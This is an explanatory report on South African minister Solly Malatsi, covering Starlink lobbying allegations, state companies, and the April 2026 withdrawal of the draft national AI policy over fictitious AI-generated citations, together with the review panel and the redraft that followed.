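The suspicion that Malatsi was helping Starlink grew in mid-2026. News24 reported that Resolve Communications, the public affairs firm of former DA leader Tony Leon, had tried to arrange meetings between government ministers and its private clients, including Starlink representatives. Resolve called the claims baseless. Leon denied wrongdoing and said nobody had produced evidence for the claims, according to *Malatsi addresses Starlink lobbying allegations* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

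Diko asked Malatsi to explain himself by 6 July, and he replied by letter the day before. The letter is the most detailed public account of his contact with the firm, though it is his own. He wrote that Resolve had approached his office twice:

- On 1 November 2024 it contacted him about a company that packages and distributes SIM cards. The stakeholder manager in his office met the company on 18 November to discuss improperly registered cards.
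- In June 2025 it asked about a radio station, Hot 102.7 FM, that wanted to change its licence. His office scheduled a meeting for July, then cancelled it and referred the matter to ICASA.

Malatsi also recalled at least two phone calls with Resolve's chief executive, Paul Boughey. One was about the SIM card company, and in the other Boughey asked how to get a copy of the Government Gazette containing the policy direction on ownership. The second call shows that Resolve was interested in the direction, but by Malatsi's account the government had already published it, so the call could not have influenced its wording.

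Malatsi wrote that he had met SpaceX once, in September 2024. He and his chief of staff met Ryan Goodnight, a company representative, for what he described as an introductory meeting. His office had arranged it directly with Robert Appelbaum. Malatsi denied that Resolve had set up the meeting, as *Malatsi denies Starlink lobbying claims* (Patel, 2026) also reported. By his dates, the meeting took place more than a month before Resolve first contacted his office and about eight months before he published the draft direction.

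Malatsi listed five other satellite companies or projects he had held meetings with, including Amazon's and two from China, and said none of the meetings dealt with individual licence applications. He pointed out that President Cyril Ramaphosa had met Musk and that the president's spokesperson had expected Starlink to come up.

McLeod (2026), in *Malatsi comes out swinging in Starlink lobbying row*, reported that Malatsi insisted nobody had influenced him into a policy the DA had already promised. A promise made before he took office would help explain why he pursued the change, but it would not rule out lobbying over the details. Schutters (2026), in *Minister Malatsi stands firm on Resolve lobbying position at device handover*, reported that he still faced questions about Resolve a week later, at an event to hand tablets to social workers in Cape Town, and did not change his account. The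 public evidence shows that Resolve had access to the minister's office on behalf of clients, but not that it arranged his Starlink meeting or shaped the direction.

### State companies

Malatsi argues that the state can no longer afford to rescue companies that cannot sustain themselves. In his August 2026 interview with Mzekandaba, he said the companies' leaders had done too little to generate revenue and had relied on "bottomless state funding". He took a similar position on the Post Office as an opposition MP. He has been less strict with the SABC, and his department supported its requests for billions of rand. This exception makes his general rule harder to apply, but it is defensible because the SABC has public duties that advertisers may not pay for, such as broadcasting in all the official languages.

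Malatsi's clearest progress has been in filling boards. He said in the same interview that every state body in his portfolio had a full board, unlike when he arrived, although the term of the Film and Publication Board's council was nearly over. He still described SITA as a "bugbear" because it struggled to meet the government's technology needs. He wanted to give its new leadership time while the government reviewed SITA's business model. Full boards may make these companies easier to govern, but several remain short of cash.

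### Standing in the party and Cabinet

Malatsi has kept his position in the DA despite these setbacks. In April 2026 he backed Geordin Hill-Lewis, the mayor of Cape Town and a fellow graduate of the party's Young Leaders Programme, to succeed John Steenhuisen as leader. He also signalled that the party's Cabinet posts could change. On 12 April the federal congress elected Hill-Lewis as leader and re-elected Malatsi as a deputy federal chairperson. Two weeks later Malatsi withdrew the draft AI policy.

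Malatsi kept communications in Ramaphosa's June reshuffle and was still the minister in December 2026.

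## AI policy: the G20 year, the withdrawn draft and the redraft

South Africa had no national AI policy when Malatsi became minister, and it still had none in December 2026. His department published a full draft in April 2026, but he withdrew it 16 days later because it cited academic articles that do not exist. The department is now rewriting it.

### The 2024 framework and the G20 year

The department began work on AI policy before Malatsi arrived, setting up an expert advisory council in April 2024, according to Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework*. On 14 August, six weeks after Malatsi took his oath, it released a draft policy framework for public input, according to Madondo's *The National AI Policy Framework*. It published the framework again on 25 October and took comments until 29 November.

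The framework set out themes for a later policy and created no rules. Its drafters used a planning method called the Futures Triangle, according to the OECD's *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2026). The method weighs current pressures to adopt AI against the future people hope for and the obstacles they have inherited. Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024), of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, counted nine "strategic pillars" and wanted clearer plans for carrying them out.

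South Africa chaired the G20, a forum of large economies, from December 2024 to November 2025. It set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation, and Malatsi's department led the G20's working group on the digital economy. The declaration leaders adopted in Johannesburg in November 2025 covered AI, but members do not have to turn its commitments into law. At home, the department was still turning its framework into a policy.

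### What the draft proposed

The result was the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), an 86-page document based on the framework and the 32 submissions on it. The draft aimed to use AI to create jobs, reduce costs and narrow inequality, and prioritised education, healthcare and agriculture. It proposed AI lessons from primary school onwards, supercomputing facilities for small companies, and live translation between the country's 12 official languages. The government would also offer tax breaks, grants and subsidies to encourage companies to collaborate, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

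TechCentral counted seven new institutions in the draft. They included:

- a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Regulatory Authority, to guide the development of AI and oversee compliance
- a National AI Safety Institute
- an AI Insurance Superfund, to compensate people harmed by AI when it is unclear who is liable

The drafters modelled the superfund on the Road Accident Fund, the troubled state body that compensates crash victims, according to The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework*. They also wanted an ombudsperson for AI.

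The draft's approach to risk resembled the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses. The government would first publish draft rules against "unacceptable" risks. In 2026/27 it would introduce requirements for high-risk uses and draft requirements for medium and low risks. The remaining measures would follow in 2027/28. Separate working groups would adapt the policy to sectors such as energy and transport. The department deliberately left much of the wording open and called the draft a "work-in-progress".

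The timetable was already out of date when the draft came out, because it scheduled the finished policy for the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days earlier.

### Sixteen days in April

Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March 2026, in a decision combined with a special sitting on 1 April. Malatsi signed the notice on 9 April, and it appeared in the Government Gazette the next day. The public had until 10 June to respond.

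On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to Malatsi about problems with the draft. News24 reported the next day that at least six of its 67 references were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*. The drafters had attributed some of them to real publications, including the *South African Journal of Philosophy* and *AI & Society*, whose editors confirmed they had never published the articles. Diko, who chairs the portfolio committee, was among those who called for the draft to be withdrawn.

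Malatsi withdrew the draft AI policy on Sunday 26 April. He said in a statement carried by the government news agency, SAnews (*Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026), that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility. He thought the most plausible explanation was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

A language model writes by predicting likely text, one piece at a time, from patterns in its training material. References follow a regular pattern of surname, year, title and journal, so a model can produce a convincing one for an article that doesn't exist. It may combine a common surname with a real journal and a title that suits the argument, all without checking a library catalogue. Some AI tools can search for sources, but somebody still has to confirm that the article exists and supports the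 claim.

For example, the draft justified its treatment of high-risk AI by citing a 2024 article by "Müller Schmidt" in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*. The citation looked plausible because the journal is real and there are scholars called Schmidt, but the article does not exist, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The newspaper also reported that the errors affected three of the policy's six main themes.

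### Which checks failed

Malatsi's explanation became more detailed over the following months. In a radio interview in April, he conceded that vigilance had been "insufficient" but also spoke of "a feeling of being misled" (Goba, 2026, *Malatsi says there'll be consequences for those responsible*). The department had assumed that the people working on the draft would act professionally.

Malatsi gave the portfolio committee more detail on 26 May, saying that officials had not disclosed their use of AI or marked any references as unverified. The department had no system of its own for catching either omission. According to ITWeb, he also accepted some of the blame for what he called "oversight from my end", because his office had not checked each reference.

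By September he had a shorter version, which became the headline of *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026). He also insisted that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). Both statements can be true if his office challenged the text but ignored the sources. But one official could perhaps have looked up the 67 references in a day or two.

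The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told the committee that the references originated in a Chilean document that officials had translated and used as background. But when Diko asked whether the fictitious references had passed from that document into South African policy, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. A Chilean document seems unlikely to have cited the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, so it may not be the source of all six references. Jordan-Dyani also said that two officials had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it.

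### Who should answer for it

From the start, Malatsi promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and quality control. Moyo (2026) reported on 1 May, in *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*, that the department had suspended two officials, whom it did not name. The problem was not unique to Malatsi's department. The Department of Home Affairs had just suspended two senior officials over the use of AI in a white paper, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy*.

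Diko accused Malatsi of looking for a "scape-bot". Daily Maverick argued that, whoever had been in charge of quality checks, Malatsi had signed the Gazette notice and the leadership questions now rested with him. Dean Macpherson, the public works minister and a fellow DA member, defended him. At the May hearing, MPs worried that the two officials would take the blame for the department's weak oversight. Malatsi agreed that the failure went beyond individuals and said the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

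The critics are right that a minister answers for what he publishes, and Malatsi's own failure to check weakened his claim that he was misled. In his favour, he withdrew the whole draft two days after Article One's letter rather than just correcting the reference list. Cabinet, where the ANC is the largest party, had also approved the text without noticing the problem, though ministers normally rely on the sponsoring department to check a draft's sources.

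Jordan-Dyani told the committee that disciplinary hearings would begin within weeks and that the department intended to finish the process within 60 days. She said that suspension did not imply guilt and promised to report the outcome. The investigation was still under way in mid-June, according to ITWeb (2026), and it was not yet clear who had inserted the references or at what stage.

### Criticism of the substance

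Malatsi told MPs that few people had contested much of the draft's substance before the references came to light. That is weak evidence of support, because the public had had only two weeks to read the draft and some of the criticism was serious.

Stafford Masie, a technology investor, warned in an open letter that the government risked "regulating away" the country's part in the global AI economy by putting governance ahead of investment in infrastructure. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) similarly argued that the drafters had treated AI mainly as a technology to govern, and had given South African companies that build their own models little idea of what support to expect. It also noted that the plans depended on computing facilities and networks that the country has yet to build.

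DLA Piper's questions about enforcement are harder to answer. The drafters wanted organisations to explain decisions made with AI, but did not specify how detailed the explanations had to be. They also did not say who would pay into the superfund, who could claim from it or how it would calculate compensation. The firm assumed that taxpayers would fund it. Some vagueness is normal in a first draft, and the department had invited experts to help define terms. But several new public bodies and a compensation fund would be expensive for a government with little money to spare, even if the draft's references had been real.

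### The expert panel and the formal withdrawal

Malatsi announced a panel to review the draft in his budget speech on 12 May. Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs it. The other six members are:

- Vukosi Marivate, an AI researcher at the University of Pretoria
- Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, whose researchers had criticised the 2024 framework
- Heather Irvine, a technology lawyer at the firm Bowmans
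- Tshepo Feela, a member of the National Planning Commission
- Jabu Mtsweni, head of cybersecurity research at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research
- Lufuno Tshikalange, a lawyer at Tshikosi Attorneys

The panel advises the department, which writes the policy. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*, the members assess whether the draft's positions are sound, identify sections to change or remove, and give a final opinion on whether the new text reflects their recommendations. They also recommend real sources to replace the fictitious ones. In doing so, they may look for evidence that fits the department's existing positions, because that is easier than asking whether the evidence supports them. Their power to recommend removing a section is some protection against this.

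Before the 26 May hearing, the committee had asked the department to explain the consequences of the withdrawal, the plan for a credible new policy and the action against those responsible, according to Parliament of South Africa (2026). MPs were left unsatisfied, as they felt that officials had focused on remedies and said too little about what had happened. They also questioned how Malatsi had chosen the panel and what it would cost. He replied that the members were unpaid and that the department would cover only expenses such as travel and venues.

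Asked whether the government had the capability to lead on AI policy by itself, Malatsi said, "The truth of the matter is we don't." He hoped that officials would learn from working with the panel. He and Jordan-Dyani planned internal rules that would require officials to disclose their use of AI and verify what it produced, rather than a ban on using it for official work. Malatsi said a department cannot depend on disclosure alone, since some people will leave it out, deliberately or by accident.

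The draft remained formally in place until June. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, announced on 5 June that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal. Malatsi had signed the notice on 4 June, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) took effect on publication on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments. Malatsi had announced the withdrawal before getting Cabinet's approval, as he had with the SABC Bill in 2024, but this time Cabinet agreed.

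### The redraft

In May the department planned to complete the panel's review by August and the new draft by September. Cabinet would consider it in November and December, and the public could comment from January 2027. Malatsi wanted a final policy by the end of the financial year in March.

By September he was promising only to put the new draft before Cabinet by March 2027. The drafting team's deadline was 30 November, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the text will remain confidential until Cabinet approves it, after which the public can comment. If Cabinet approves the draft in March and allows another 60 days for comment, the department will still have to revise it and return to Cabinet, so a final policy before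 mid-2027 is unlikely.

In November officials left MPs uninformed about the policy, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). This was in the news on 24 November, six days before the drafting deadline. Because the text was confidential and officials gave no briefing, neither Parliament nor the public could directly check whether the team finished on time. The first draft failed because nobody checked it properly, so secrecy is harder to defend here, even though ministers often keep a text confidential until Cabinet has seen it.

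The delay also weakens the department's position. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026) reports that MPs have begun to consider a dedicated AI Act. Such an Act could create enforceable duties, which a policy cannot. President Cyril Ramaphosa's separate AI action plan could also be ready before Malatsi's draft reaches Cabinet.

### Malatsi's public position on AI

Malatsi speaks about AI mostly as a question of who benefits from it. On 9 July 2026 he told a conference on government communication that people who cannot afford to get online are missing from the data officials analyse, so a government relying on that data will overlook them (Malatsi 2026, *Government Social Media Summit*). He argued that digital services could make government "more humane" by sparing people queues and repeated forms. But if they worked only for people with good phones, cheap data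 and fluent English, he said, the state would have built "a premium service layer for the already included".

This puts connectivity first, which suits a communications minister whose powers lie mainly in telecoms. It also follows from his wish to bring in more satellite operators. The argument is less useful for deciding what to do when an AI system is unfair to someone who already has internet access, a problem the withdrawn draft at least tried to address.

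Since April, Malatsi's ethical argument has been about human oversight. He called the fake references proof that "vigilant human oversight" of AI is critical. This lesson is sensible but narrow, because checking an AI system's output does not settle which decisions officials should leave to it.

In August he rejected the idea that South Africa must align with either Washington or Beijing on AI, according to *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral* (van Rooyen, 2026). He returned to the theme of national independence on 21 September in *National Digital Sovereignty Agenda* (Malatsi, 2026), a speech at GovTech, the government's annual technology conference in Durban. He told delegates that at least 98% of households had an internet connection but that many still found it too expensive. He admitted that government systems remained as fragmented as they had been a year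 earlier. He wanted departments to share data more easily and citizens to trust that their data was secure and that government "remains autonomous".

Speakers at the conference used "digital sovereignty" in several ways. Stella Bvuma, who chairs the board of SITA, the state's technology agency, defined it in practical terms as knowing where data is stored, who can access it and how services will continue if a supplier fails (Tredger, 2026, *Sovereignty at the forefront of govt digital transformation strategy*). By that definition, a country can buy foreign technology and remain sovereign if it can switch suppliers. This definition would reconcile Malatsi's language about autonomy with his efforts to attract foreign satellite companies, but meeting it requires skills that he told Parliament the government lacks in AI policy.

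In the September speech, Malatsi acknowledged concern about catastrophic risk by mentioning "serious conversations" about AI's "future risks to humanity," but the remark did not address loss of control or propose a response.
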